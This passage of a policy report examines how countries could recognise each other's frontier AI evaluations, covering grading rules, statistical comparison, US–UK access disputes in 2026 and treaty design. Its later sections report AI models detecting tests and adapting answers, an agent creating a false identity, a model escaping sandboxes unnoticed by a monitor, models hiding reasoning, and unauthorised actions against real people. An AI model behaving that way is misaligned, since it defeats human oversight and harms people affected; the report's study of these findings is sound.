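| Grading | Use the same rules and graders for every model, and check AI graders against humans | A difference between graders looks like a difference between models |
| Prompts | Refine them on separate questions and record each change | The score is too high because the evaluator tuned the prompts to the test |
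| Settings | Report the reasoning effort, and record randomness settings and the number of attempts | One evaluator gives the model more chances than another |
| Model | Record the version and the company running it | An evaluator unknowingly tests a weaker copy |
| Safeguards | State whether they were on, and why | A refusal looks like a lack of ability |
| Logs | Keep full records of the model's work and the grading | Nobody can find the cause of a disagreement |

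The guide lets evaluators use different prompts for different models when measuring the most each model can do, because a prompt that works well for one may work badly for another. It suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and keeping the rest unseen for the final score.

These rules would make A's report much easier to check. However, the guide tells evaluators to keep their logs and does not require them to send the logs to a foreign regulator. It does not cover how to interpret results or test safeguards, and it does not give full guidance on agents, although it says many of its practices apply to them. The simulated network attack in the worked example is an agent test, so A and B would need to agree on further rules. After meeting in Seoul in July 2026, the Network's members planned to work on agents next, according to AISI.

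The guide does not specify whether cheaper versions of a test are acceptable or which steps a poorly funded evaluator should prioritize. Those answers would determine whether smaller members can produce reports that larger ones accept.

### Sending every laboratory the same sample

In proficiency tests, where many laboratories measure the same sample, the organiser compares each result with a reference value. A common measure is

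z = (laboratory's result − reference value) ÷ expected spread between competent laboratories.

A z-score between −2 and 2 is usually acceptable, and one below −3 or above 3 requires an investigation. Suppose the reference value for a model's success rate is 44%, and competent evaluators' results normally differ from it by about 4 percentage points. An evaluator that reports 30% gets a z-score of −3.5 and has to look for the cause.

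An open model is an unusually good sample for comparing evaluators because everyone can download identical weights. Closed models are harder to use because each evaluator depends on the developer to provide the same version. The 2024 pilot came closest to such a comparison, but it involved three institutes and easy tests. With so few participants, one poor result can distort the reference value.

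Agreement also doesn't prove that a result is right, because every evaluator might miss the same ability. An organiser could check for this by training a model to have a dangerous ability, without telling the evaluators, and seeing which of them find it.

### A worked comparison

In this invented example, the evaluators in A and B test M on the same 40 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each. A allows 20 million tokens per attempt and B allows 5 million.

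| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 400 | 400 |
| Token cap per attempt | 20 million | 5 million |
| Successes | 180 (45%) | 120 (30%) |
| Successes using no more than 5 million tokens | 128 (32%) | 120 (30%) |

The gap is 15 percentage points. Some difference is normal, because a model can solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. The standard error of the gap, a measure of its random variation, is

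√(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 400 + 0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.034.

If the two true rates were the same, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 7 points. Something other than chance must account for much of the difference.

A's logs record how many tokens M used in each attempt. In 52 of A's 180 successes, M used more than 5 million tokens, so B's cap would have stopped those attempts. Counting them as failures lowers A's success rate to 32%, and the remaining 2-point gap with B could easily be due to chance. A's higher cap therefore accounts for about 13 points of the original 15-point gap. Seah and colleagues used the same kind of recount to estimate scores under smaller caps. The result is approximate because a model may work differently when it is told its token limit, but A could check it by rerunning some tasks with B's cap.

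If B's regulator set a 40% threshold, it would pass M on its own evaluator's result and reject it on A's. The two sides could resolve the dispute by exchanging token counts, which reveal no dangerous instructions. They would also need enough attempts to distinguish a real effect from chance. With only ten each, chance could produce a gap of about 40 points, so they could not tell whether the larger budget had made a difference.

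### Models that recognise a test

In the 2025 agent exercise, one agent agreed to create a false identity but described the task as an exercise and added a warning about using "such simulations responsibly". In English alone, the graders found at least seven cases in which an agent seemed to detect that its environment was simulated. The exercise could not show whether the agents would have refused in a real setting.

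OpenAI says its newer models can often detect when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). In its guide, the Network asks evaluators to report when a model expresses this awareness, but notes that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it and that researchers do not yet know how to measure this.

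Comparing laboratories' results does not solve this problem and could hide it. If A and B use the same artificial network and M recognises it both times, they may get the same wrong answer. Common tests make scores easier to compare, but an agreement should also include some tests that each evaluator builds separately and does not share in advance.

### Models and tests that change

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company that builds on another developer's model may not control its updates or even hear about them. This undermines the usual assumption in safety certification that the approved product stays the same. The Network's guide also warns that a provider can weaken a model without anyone noticing if it compresses the model to save computing power or sets it up badly.

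B's regulator could repeat a small part of A's test on the version that customers receive. With a hundred attempts at short tasks, it could estimate the success rate to within about ten percentage points, which is enough to detect a large change. It would need access without filters for a fair comparison.

Evaluators also change their tests. UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after its agents acted against real people during the cyber exercise of summer 2026. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI then tightened controls on internet access and added live monitoring. A model that scores lower under the new conditions may be just as capable as one that scored higher under the old ones. AISI could measure the effect by retesting an older model under the new controls.

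### Reasoning that is harder to follow

Evaluators often read a model's written reasoning to learn why it failed a task, for example because it lacked the ability, met a software fault or chose not to try. This evidence is becoming less reliable. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people oversee models are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

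The Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) gives some of AISI's figures. Without writing out its working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The earlier models AISI tested solved only problems that would take such a student about six minutes. Newer models are also better at leaving particular information out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do so over very long texts.

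AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments meant to contain them, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried. Earlier models did so in less than 15%. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. AISI was testing a pre-release version with safeguards off.

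These findings make transcripts less useful to B's regulator, because even a complete record of M's written reasoning may not show why M stopped or whether it recognised that it was being tested. B would have more reason to ask for a rerun under different conditions, which requires access to M as well as A's files.

### How long a result stays useful

Nobody has established a standard for how long an AI evaluation stays valid, and the period should depend on what the evaluators found. If they show that a particular version of M can carry out an attack, the finding does not expire, because that version can still do it under the same conditions. A failure to carry out the attack is weaker evidence, because someone may later find a better prompt, connect M to better tools or give it a larger budget.

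A reasonable rule would let B rely on a reassuring result for three months, or up to six if repeating part of the test gave a similar score. Anthropic released a model roughly every three months in 2025, and the EU Code's normal deadline for updated reports is six months. These periods are a judgment based on the pace of releases, since no study has measured how quickly results go out of date.

Reliance should end sooner if the developer changes the model, gives it powerful new tools or weakens its safeguards, or if an evaluator finds a much better way to draw out the ability being tested. An accident or an unexplained difference between two evaluators' results should also prompt a new test.

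B's decision about M also needs review, even if M has not changed. UK AISI found that two recent open models were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If B kept M off the market because of its hacking ability, attackers might be able to download a similar model within months. A's measurement would still be correct, but the ban would protect B much less.

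## How cooperation on AI evaluation has held up since 2024

British and American evaluators have kept working together through changes of government in both countries, although no treaty obliges them to. In 2026 the US government twice restricted foreign access to new American models, and both times it relented within weeks. Britain's AISI regained access but still needs US government permission and the goodwill of a few companies.

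### The memorandum and the Network

Britain and the United States signed a memorandum of understanding in April 2024, about five months after announcing their AI safety institutes. According to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, the institutes planned to align their scientific methods, share information about models' capabilities and risks, and run at least one joint test on a publicly available model. They would also explore staff exchanges, and both governments would seek similar partnerships with other countries.

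The two institutes did much of this within the year. That autumn they tested an open Meta model with Singapore. In November they and their partners launched the International Network in San Francisco, with the American institute as its first chair. The two institutes also examined OpenAI's o1 before its December release.

The memorandum was a plan for two institutes to work together. Neither government committed to accepting the other's results, and such memoranda normally create no legal duties. Developers did not sign it, so it gave neither institute a right to test their models.

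### What changed after January 2025

Both ministers who signed the memorandum were out of office within ten months. Britain's new Labour government renamed its institute in February 2025, replacing "Safety" with "Security", and told it to focus on crime and national security instead of questions such as bias. The Trump administration renamed the American institute in June and told it to resist burdensome foreign regulation. In late 2025 the Network also dropped "safety" from its name, and Britain took over as coordinator.

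The Network's membership stayed the same. The United States remained a member even after announcing in January 2026 that it would leave 66 international bodies. It took part less regularly, however. The American centre did not join the joint exercises of 2025, but it worked with AISI on the Kimi K3 assessment in July 2026.

The two evaluators' work also seems to have survived a trade dispute. In September 2025 their governments signed a technology deal that included closer ties between the evaluators. Washington reportedly suspended the deal that December over unrelated trade disagreements. Seven months later the evaluators published the Kimi K3 findings together.

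Some cooperation needs nobody's permission. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that evaluators in several countries, including the United States, use Inspect, the testing software that AISI gives away. To end this cooperation, a politician would have to make engineers replace a tool they already rely on.

### American export controls in June 2026

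In an executive order on 2 June 2026, the US government asked developers to submit new models for government testing 30 days before general release. The administration had reportedly wanted 90 days until companies lobbied against it, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Submission was voluntary, but ten days later the government used compulsory powers.

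On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company now needed a licence to give any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees. The firm called this use of export controls unprecedented. According to a University of Surrey paper, Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

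The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. AISI, the US government and private testers had all attacked those safeguards before launch, and none had found a method that worked across a wide range of tasks. Anthropic argued that the new technique was narrow and exposed only minor flaws that other models could also find. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion. But whether or not Anthropic was right, favourable results from several evaluators did not stop the government from acting on new information. Country B's regulator would face the same problem if it accepted such a result and then received a similar warning.

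Allies had no notice of the controls. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost that access within days. SC Magazine UK reported that Legion, a start-up that makes AI for lawyers, sued on 23 June because its developers in Canada could no longer use the models. On 26 June the government let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. The government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to DW.

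The US controls worried evaluators in other countries. At a July meeting in Seoul, delegates from national institutes asked for earlier access to US government information before any similar controls. Kim Myuhng-joo, head of South Korea's institute, described the request in Yoo (2026), *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*. The request was modest, since advance warning would not have given them access to the models.

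The US government kept control by other means. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that companies needed government approval for the lists of partners allowed to use their most sensitive models. The White House described the programme, called Gold Eagle, as voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

### The request to withhold models from Britain

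Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic said that only American organisations had access and that it was working with the US government to include foreign partners "as quickly as possible". It did not say who had decided to leave AISI out. The same week, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so Britain had not lost access to every American developer.

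The Cabinet Office said AISI continued to work closely with companies, "including Anthropic", but British officials feared that American developers were becoming protectionist, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, called Anthropic's decision to skip the tests "just the start of what is to come". He argued that Washington now treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and may see a British-led network of institutes as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The Next Web also said the withheld model might be an exception, and suggested watching whether Anthropic gave AISI its next frontier model before release.

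On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold their new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to that week's launches. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, and that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg.

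The stated reason was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. This is plausible for a model that can find unknown software flaws, because the US government would want to repair its own systems first. A senior official also told Politico that "they're American companies" and that the policy was for the US to review every new frontier model first. That policy is hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra, unless US agencies had already finished reviewing it.

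The request also offered less protection once the models were on sale. AISI could presumably use the public versions like any other customer, but not the unfiltered ones.

### How access came back

Britain did not retaliate or publicly complain of a broken promise. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied the White House privately, and on 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the reversal covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

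Neither President Trump's representatives nor the two companies immediately responded to Reuters' questions about the report, according to The Straits Times. Later events suggest the report was accurate. AISI tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before release, with the model's safeguards off. On 23 October, AISI published a report on its summer cyber-testing incident, and Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) at the same time.

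Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two news reports. The White House must have made its request before the first report, and AISI had gone without Mythos 5.1 for more than 17 days.

| Restriction in 2026 | Form | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export licence required by law | 12 June | 30 June | 18 days |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic gave access only to American organisations | 1 September | Reversal reported 11 October | About 40 days, if the reversal covered this model |
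| New OpenAI and Anthropic models | White House request | Reported 24 September | Reversal reported 11 October | About 17 days |

Each of these gaps is much shorter than the 280 days Europe waited for a replacement for Safe Harbor, but testing before release has to fit into a few weeks. If a developer gave both governments a model 30 days before launch and AISI had to wait 17 days for a US review, AISI would have 13 days left for testing. A third country that relied on AISI's reports would have had no report on Mythos 5.1 when the model came out.

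### Why nobody had broken an agreement

The 2024 memorandum covered work between the institutes and did not entitle AISI to a company's unreleased models. AISI got access through voluntary arrangements with developers, and a company that withheld a model broke no British law. The White House had only made a request. Britain therefore had no grounds to allege a breach and no dispute procedure to use.

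Informality probably made the reversal easier. The administration did not have to repeal a rule, pay compensation or admit a violation, and Britain did not have to decide whether to suspend anything in return. Informality also made the interruption easy to begin, because an official could ask two companies to hold back their models without notifying London or giving reasons to a court.

AISI also depends for access on companies whose failures it makes public. On 4 August it reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations during its tests. Anthropic released the next Mythos model four weeks later without AISI's involvement. No public evidence connects the two events, and the joint timing of the October reports suggests that relations were good. Still, an evaluator that cannot demand access has to consider whether a company will respond to a critical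 report by withholding its next model.

### Britain's renewed partnership with Canada

Britain and Canada renewed their AI security partnership on 13 October, two days after The Telegraph's report. The timing may be a coincidence, because the renewal built on an agreement from May 2024.

In the Cabinet Office announcement, the two governments said they would hold regular exchanges on what frontier models can do, emerging risks and evaluation methods. They promised only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. If they carry out those plans, each institute would learn how the other works, which a regulator would want to know before relying on the other's reports.

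The partnership gives neither country another source of American models. If the White House told developers to keep a model from all foreign testers, AISI and its Canadian counterpart would both lose access. Their plan to send sensitive reports through Five Eyes channels also relies on an intelligence alliance whose largest member is the United States.

### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November a larger group of nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

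The signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test protocols, benchmarks and results. They also recognised that the International Network could help make results from different countries comparable. The text published by the Dutch government sets no deadline for any of this and names no body to check compliance.

The signatories came closest to mutual recognition in a sentence about developers' duties, which refers to safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". A government could use that wording to recognise a foreign standard, but the sentence concerns the rules a company must follow. Nothing in the declaration obliges a government to accept another country's test results.

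Of the Network's ten members, only Britain, Canada, France and Japan signed. The United States, the EU as a body, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea did not. China, which is outside the Network, did not sign either, nor did Google or Meta.

Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the declaration, although the US government did not. Their commitment to support independent evaluation applies "where appropriate" and must be consistent with "existing practices and arrangements". A company could therefore honour the declaration and still withhold a model from AISI at the White House's request.

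Some Chinese experts support comparable tests despite China's absence. In November the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-hosted organisation, published a report by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, with contributors from Chinese developers and several European institutions. They called for countries to coordinate evaluations to produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence", an aim close to that of the Paris signatories. They also assessed 24 countries' preparations and found clear gaps in how information about risks is shared across borders. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The report does not represent any government's position, and no institution yet connects Chinese evaluators with the Network.

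### The White House Accord

The United States has taken a different approach. On 29 September, while the US request to withhold models from Britain was still in force, American developers joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Arnold & Porter describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Butcher notes that Trump has argued American developers should largely police themselves.

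Reuters reported the first deadlines in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Of the six, only Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the Paris Declaration.

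Neither of the steps due in December requires a company to involve a foreign evaluator or send its auditor's report to another government. Both concern audits of internal controls, in which an auditor checks, for example, whether a company follows its own procedure before releasing a model, while most of AISI's work measures what models can do. A good audit could help country B's regulator decide how far to trust a developer's own tests, but it would not show whether model M can break into a network.

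The auditors could still give foreign regulators evidence that does not depend on AISI's access, if the companies let the auditors use published standards and share their findings. If the reports stay between the companies and the White House, foreign governments will know only that an audit took place.

Congress could change these arrangements. Democrats won both houses in the November midterms and take control in January 2027, and the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the agenda (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, November 2026). A new law could make the American testing centre's position more secure or set terms for sharing its results, but the president could veto it. The bill that a House committee approved in June will lapse if the outgoing Congress does not pass it by early January, and its supporters would then have to reintroduce it.

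### Why the record supports only weak conclusions

Cooperation resumed quickly after both interruptions of 2026, but two recoveries are very little evidence that future ones would be quick. Even if each interruption had only a 22% chance of ending within weeks, both would do so about one time in twenty. The two cases are also closely related, since they began about three months apart under the same president, and both involved Anthropic and arose from fears about hacking. A different dispute, such as one over trade or British regulation of American companies, might last much longer.

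In September, McBride said that any British strategy relying on AISI beyond the next two years was "unserious". The October reversal is evidence that Washington had not decided to exclude allies, but his forecast could still prove right because the administration did not rule out making the same request again.

Courts have played almost no part in this history, because no government has made an adequacy-style decision about AI evaluations that a judge could annul. Informal cooperation survived partly because it created so little for anyone to challenge. Its survival is therefore weak evidence of how a binding agreement would fare once companies and regulators had legal rights under it.

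No regulator had to decide what to do about a missing report, either. When Anthropic left AISI out of testing Mythos 5.1, no foreign authority needed AISI's findings to allow the model on the market. Under mutual recognition, a 40-day gap could force a regulator to either approve a model that nobody it trusts has tested or keep the model out. Officials might then be less patient than Britain was.

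Some interruptions may also have gone unreported. The September request became public because people familiar with it spoke to Politico, and the official who defended it described it as existing policy. If earlier requests delayed British tests without being reported, access was less reliable before September than it appeared.

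## Designing an agreement for court rulings, surveillance disputes and new governments

An agreement to recognise AI evaluations is most likely to last if governments accept each other's test results, decide for themselves what to do about each model, and keep another way of testing. Careful drafting can limit the damage from a court ruling or a spying scandal, but it can do much less when a government stops its developers from giving models to foreign testers.

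### Four ways to share the work

*Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) suggested that AISI and the EU AI Office recognise each other's evaluation results, perhaps beginning with a memorandum. Each could then specialise. For example, AISI's tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers could help developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The two bodies would still work separately on sensitive information, or where their priorities differed. At the time, AISI had tested 16 models and the AI Office none, so almost all the recognised results would at first have come from AISI.

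Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed certifying whole countries. An International AI Organization would check whether a country had adopted agreed safety rules and could enforce them, and the country's regulator would oversee its companies. Other countries would refuse imports containing AI from an uncertified country, and might refuse to sell it specialised chips. Companies' secrets would stay with their home regulator, and a country without a capable regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies. But each certificate would be a judgment on a country's legal system, and the EU's Court of Justice struck down two such judgments in the Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield cases.

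An international body could do the inspections itself. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. It would set standards, monitor companies and data centres, and help countries share the benefits of AI. Critics say that software, unlike uranium, is intangible, but the paper argues that inspectors can monitor the huge amounts of equipment and energy needed to train a frontier model. Trager and colleagues worry that international inspectors would probably spread the leading companies' secrets.

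On 21 September 2026, Finland and Norway asked UN members to "explore creating" a common body that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Their joint text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), does not specify who would carry out inspections or what would happen to a country that refused them. By 25 September, 26 countries supported the call, but the United States and China did not, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026).

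The UN has since discussed AI safety without agreeing on such an institution. Finland's minister said that a special summit in Barbados on 23 November had heeded the call (Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026)). On 25 November, however, the United States and the EU objected to a much milder text affirming the UN's role in discussions of civilian AI, which a UN committee passed by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions (EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026)). Given that division, a body with inspectors is probably years away.

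Accredited private evaluators could start sooner. A developer would hire a company that an accreditation body had inspected, and regulators everywhere could use the report. Courts would find it hard to annul the report, but regulators could easily ignore it, and the developer would be paying the company that evaluates its model. A government could also forbid the developer to show its model to a foreign company, as the United States did with its export controls of June 2026.

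### The case for every country testing separately

Supporters of separate testing can argue that no foreign court, spy agency or election should be able to take away the evidence a regulator relies on. A country that tests for itself can also choose tasks that resemble those in its own hospitals and power grid. And if it makes a mistake, other countries may not make the same one.

Suppose each evaluator has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability in a model. If five countries rely on one evaluator, there is a 20% chance that all five miss it. If all five test separately and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance falls to 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%.

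In practice their mistakes would be related, because evaluators use much of the same software and M might recognise all of their tests. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a blind spot that every evaluator shares, and the rest of each evaluator's 20% chance of missing the ability comes from its own mistakes. Adding a second evaluator then cuts the chance that they all miss it from 20% to about 11%, but adding three more cuts it only to about 10%.

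This is a good argument for a second test that uses different methods, but a weak one for twenty separate tests. Most countries could not run their own. Qiao and colleagues found that most of the 24 countries they assessed were weaker in technical evaluation and verification than in setting up institutions. A country that runs its own tests also still depends on foreign governments, because it needs an unfiltered copy of M.

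Several countries could get most of the benefit by recognising each other's results and requiring a second test for the most dangerous abilities. Published AI proposals contain some of the clauses they would need. The rest are inferred from agreements on data, product testing and finance, and no government has tried them on frontier models.

### A treaty with a statute behind it

The agreement should be a short treaty, and each member should pass a statute that lets its regulator use foreign evaluations as evidence. The statute would protect against a ruling that officials had no authority to rely on foreign evaluations. The European Commission lost its 1994 case over a competition agreement with the United States because it lacked authority. A statute would also be harder for a new government to undo than an executive order. Faveri and colleagues recount that the Trump administration revoked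 President Biden's order on AI in its first week and told departments to rescind actions taken under it.

B's statute matters more than the treaty. If it lets the regulator consider a report from any competent evaluator, the regulator can still consider A's reports after a court strikes down the treaty or A leaves it. Legislation can take years, but evaluators could work under a memorandum in the meantime, as Thurnherr and colleagues suggest. The proposal for a statute is an inference, and this protection would end if a later legislature repealed the law.

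### Accepting results and keeping the decision

B should promise to accept that M completed three attacks in ten attempts under the stated conditions, but should decide for itself whether that is too many. Thurnherr and colleagues likewise propose that the two sides recognise each other's results and each set their own risk thresholds. Chemical regulators have worked this way since 1981.

This clause gives the most protection against a court ruling, because B doesn't have to find that A's laws are as good as its own. A new government in B could also set a stricter threshold without leaving the agreement. But developers would face different decisions based on the same result, and B would need staff who can interpret it. If those staff merely copied A's conclusions, a judge might find that B had never made its own decision. B's regulator should therefore publish the reasons for its decision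 on each model.

### Functions instead of named agencies

The treaty should specify the functions a partner's evaluator must be able to perform, rather than name the agency. The American testing centre has had three names since 2023. The required functions could include testing outside the developer's control, keeping complete logs, and sending an unfavourable result abroad without a minister's approval. If a partner abolished its evaluator, another body able to perform these functions could take over.

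This clause is inferred from the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, which relied on the Federal Trade Commission by name. The Supreme Court weakened that framework when it let the president dismiss the FTC's commissioners at will. Different wording would not have restored the commissioners' protection from dismissal, but it could have let the US government offer a substitute without renegotiating the whole framework.

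General wording leaves more room for argument, and a government could set up a body that has the required functions only on paper. Trager and colleagues would assess whether a country's system achieves defined outcomes, as the international body on money laundering does. One useful check would be whether A's evaluator had recently sent another country a report that embarrassed one of A's own developers.

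### A separate annex for each kind of risk

Hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control could each have an annex with its own evaluators and test methods. This is an inference from the 1998 EU–US agreement, whose telecommunications annex worked even though its medicines annex stalled. Members could begin with one annex. The IAEA's safeguards also began narrowly, covering only research reactors and small power reactors around 1960, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

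Separate annexes would be most useful in a surveillance dispute, which would probably concern hacking tests because intelligence agencies are closely involved in them. B could suspend the annex on hacking tests and keep the others. However, the parties would have to negotiate each annex separately, and some dangers would not fit clearly into any one annex, such as a model that hacks into a laboratory to steal data on a virus.

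Governments can also use annexes as leverage in unrelated disputes. The EU let its agreement with Switzerland on medical devices go out of date during one such dispute. To make this harder, evaluators could update the list of tests themselves. Each change would take effect after 30 days unless a government raised a technical objection, though a determined government could still invent one.

### Competence checks and review dates

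Evaluators from other member countries should inspect A's evaluator every year, and again after any major change in its methods. Trager and colleagues propose similar checks on whole countries. They point out that the US Federal Aviation Administration does its own assessments of foreign regulators, in addition to the checks by the UN's aviation body. Regular inspections would give B evidence to show a court, and might reveal that a new government had cut the evaluator's staff.

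B should also repeat some of A's tests without warning. If one in five of A's reports contained a serious error, and a repeat always exposed it, five repeats a year would have a 67% chance of finding at least one. The repeats would take up the time of already scarce experts. They could also become less frequent as officials came to trust one another, as happened with European checks on American aircraft before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

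Each annex should have a yearly review date but no expiry date. Recognition would continue unless a government ended it and gave reasons. This clause is an inference from the Swiss stock exchange dispute, in which the European Commission could let recognition expire. Regular reviews would also help in court, because EU judges expect the Commission to keep checking that its findings about other countries are still justified. But an unreliable partner would keep its recognition until somebody acted, as happened under Safe Harbor.

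### Refusing a single result

A safeguard clause should let B refuse one result, or repeat the test, while the rest of the agreement continues. This is an inference from Common Criteria, the arrangement for certifying secure software, which let a country refuse a certificate for classified uses only. The clause would help in a surveillance dispute about one set of tests, and it would let a new government look tough without withdrawing.

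Refusal should also place a burden on B, in line with the theory of escape clauses. The agreement could require B to accept A's result unless B gives written reasons within a week and finishes its own test within 60 days. It should pause these deadlines while B waits for access to the model, because otherwise A could force B to accept the result by delaying access. B could still abuse the clause by citing national security every time, so the members should publish how often each of them uses the clause.

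### Notice, warnings and past results

A government that wants to suspend an annex should give 90 days' notice, roughly the interval between Anthropic's releases in 2025, so that evaluators could finish the tests they had started. B should still be able to act at once against a model that appears dangerous. The EU set a precedent by announcing each extension for British clearing houses early. Notice helps only with political shocks, because judges don't have to give any, and even then a government in a hurry may ignore the clause. The notice period also makes B keep accepting results for three months from a partner it may no longer trust.

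The parties should keep sharing safety warnings even while the agreement is suspended. Swiss regulators lost their place in the EU's system for monitoring medical devices over a dispute unrelated to safety. Governments have shown some willingness to share such warnings about AI. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that the signatories of the Paris Declaration pledged to share warnings about serious incidents. The United States did not sign, but President Trump's AI task force said in October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times.

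Results that B has already accepted should stay valid for as long as they would have without the suspension. That could be three months, or six if B repeats part of the test and gets a similar score. Switzerland did something similar in 2021, when it kept accepting existing EU certificates for medical devices. B may, however, keep relying on a faulty test. A court could also rule that B's recognition was void from the start, which is another reason for B to state its own grounds for each approval.

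Both the notice period and the rule on past results are inferences.

### A fallback that stays in use

B should test a few models every year without A's help, or hire an accredited private evaluator in another country to do it. European regulators could review the 737 MAX themselves because they had kept their own experts. An office that exists only on paper would need months to hire staff and build tests, and B might not have that long.

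The fallback also has to be independent of whatever has failed. After a court struck down Privacy Shield, companies switched to standard contractual clauses, which were exposed to the same American surveillance law. B's second evaluator should therefore not use A's staff or cloud providers, or rely only on A's tests.

This clause helps with all three kinds of shock, though less when the problem is access to the models. B pays for some tests that it could have had free, but it can also use them as its unannounced checks on A. The case for the clause is an inference. It is also perhaps the clause most likely to lapse, since a finance minister will ask why B is repeating work that A does well.

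### Reading files on site

B's experts should read the most sensitive files, and rerun some tasks, in a secure room at A's evaluator. A would then send fewer files abroad, leaving less for a spy agency to intercept and less personal data that could prompt a privacy lawsuit. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* supports this kind of on-site access, suggesting that auditors from an international agency could eventually run evaluations inside data centres.

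Trager and colleagues describe how the IAEA handled intelligence from governments after the discovery of secret nuclear sites in Iraq. The agency gave only a few staff access to the material, had them sign non-disclosure agreements, punished leaks and improved its security. It also kept its own ability to check what governments told it. An AI agreement could adopt all of these measures.

A could also give B a digital fingerprint of the files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. If B later suspected tampering, it could check whether the files still matched the code. B could not use it to detect files that A had falsified before making the code. This proposal is an inference.

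On-site review is slow and depends on a few people with security clearance. A might refuse them entry during a dispute, or remove embarrassing details from their notes. The visitors could be a risk too. Trager and colleagues mention that some countries are believed to have used the IAEA to discover technological secrets.

### More than two parties

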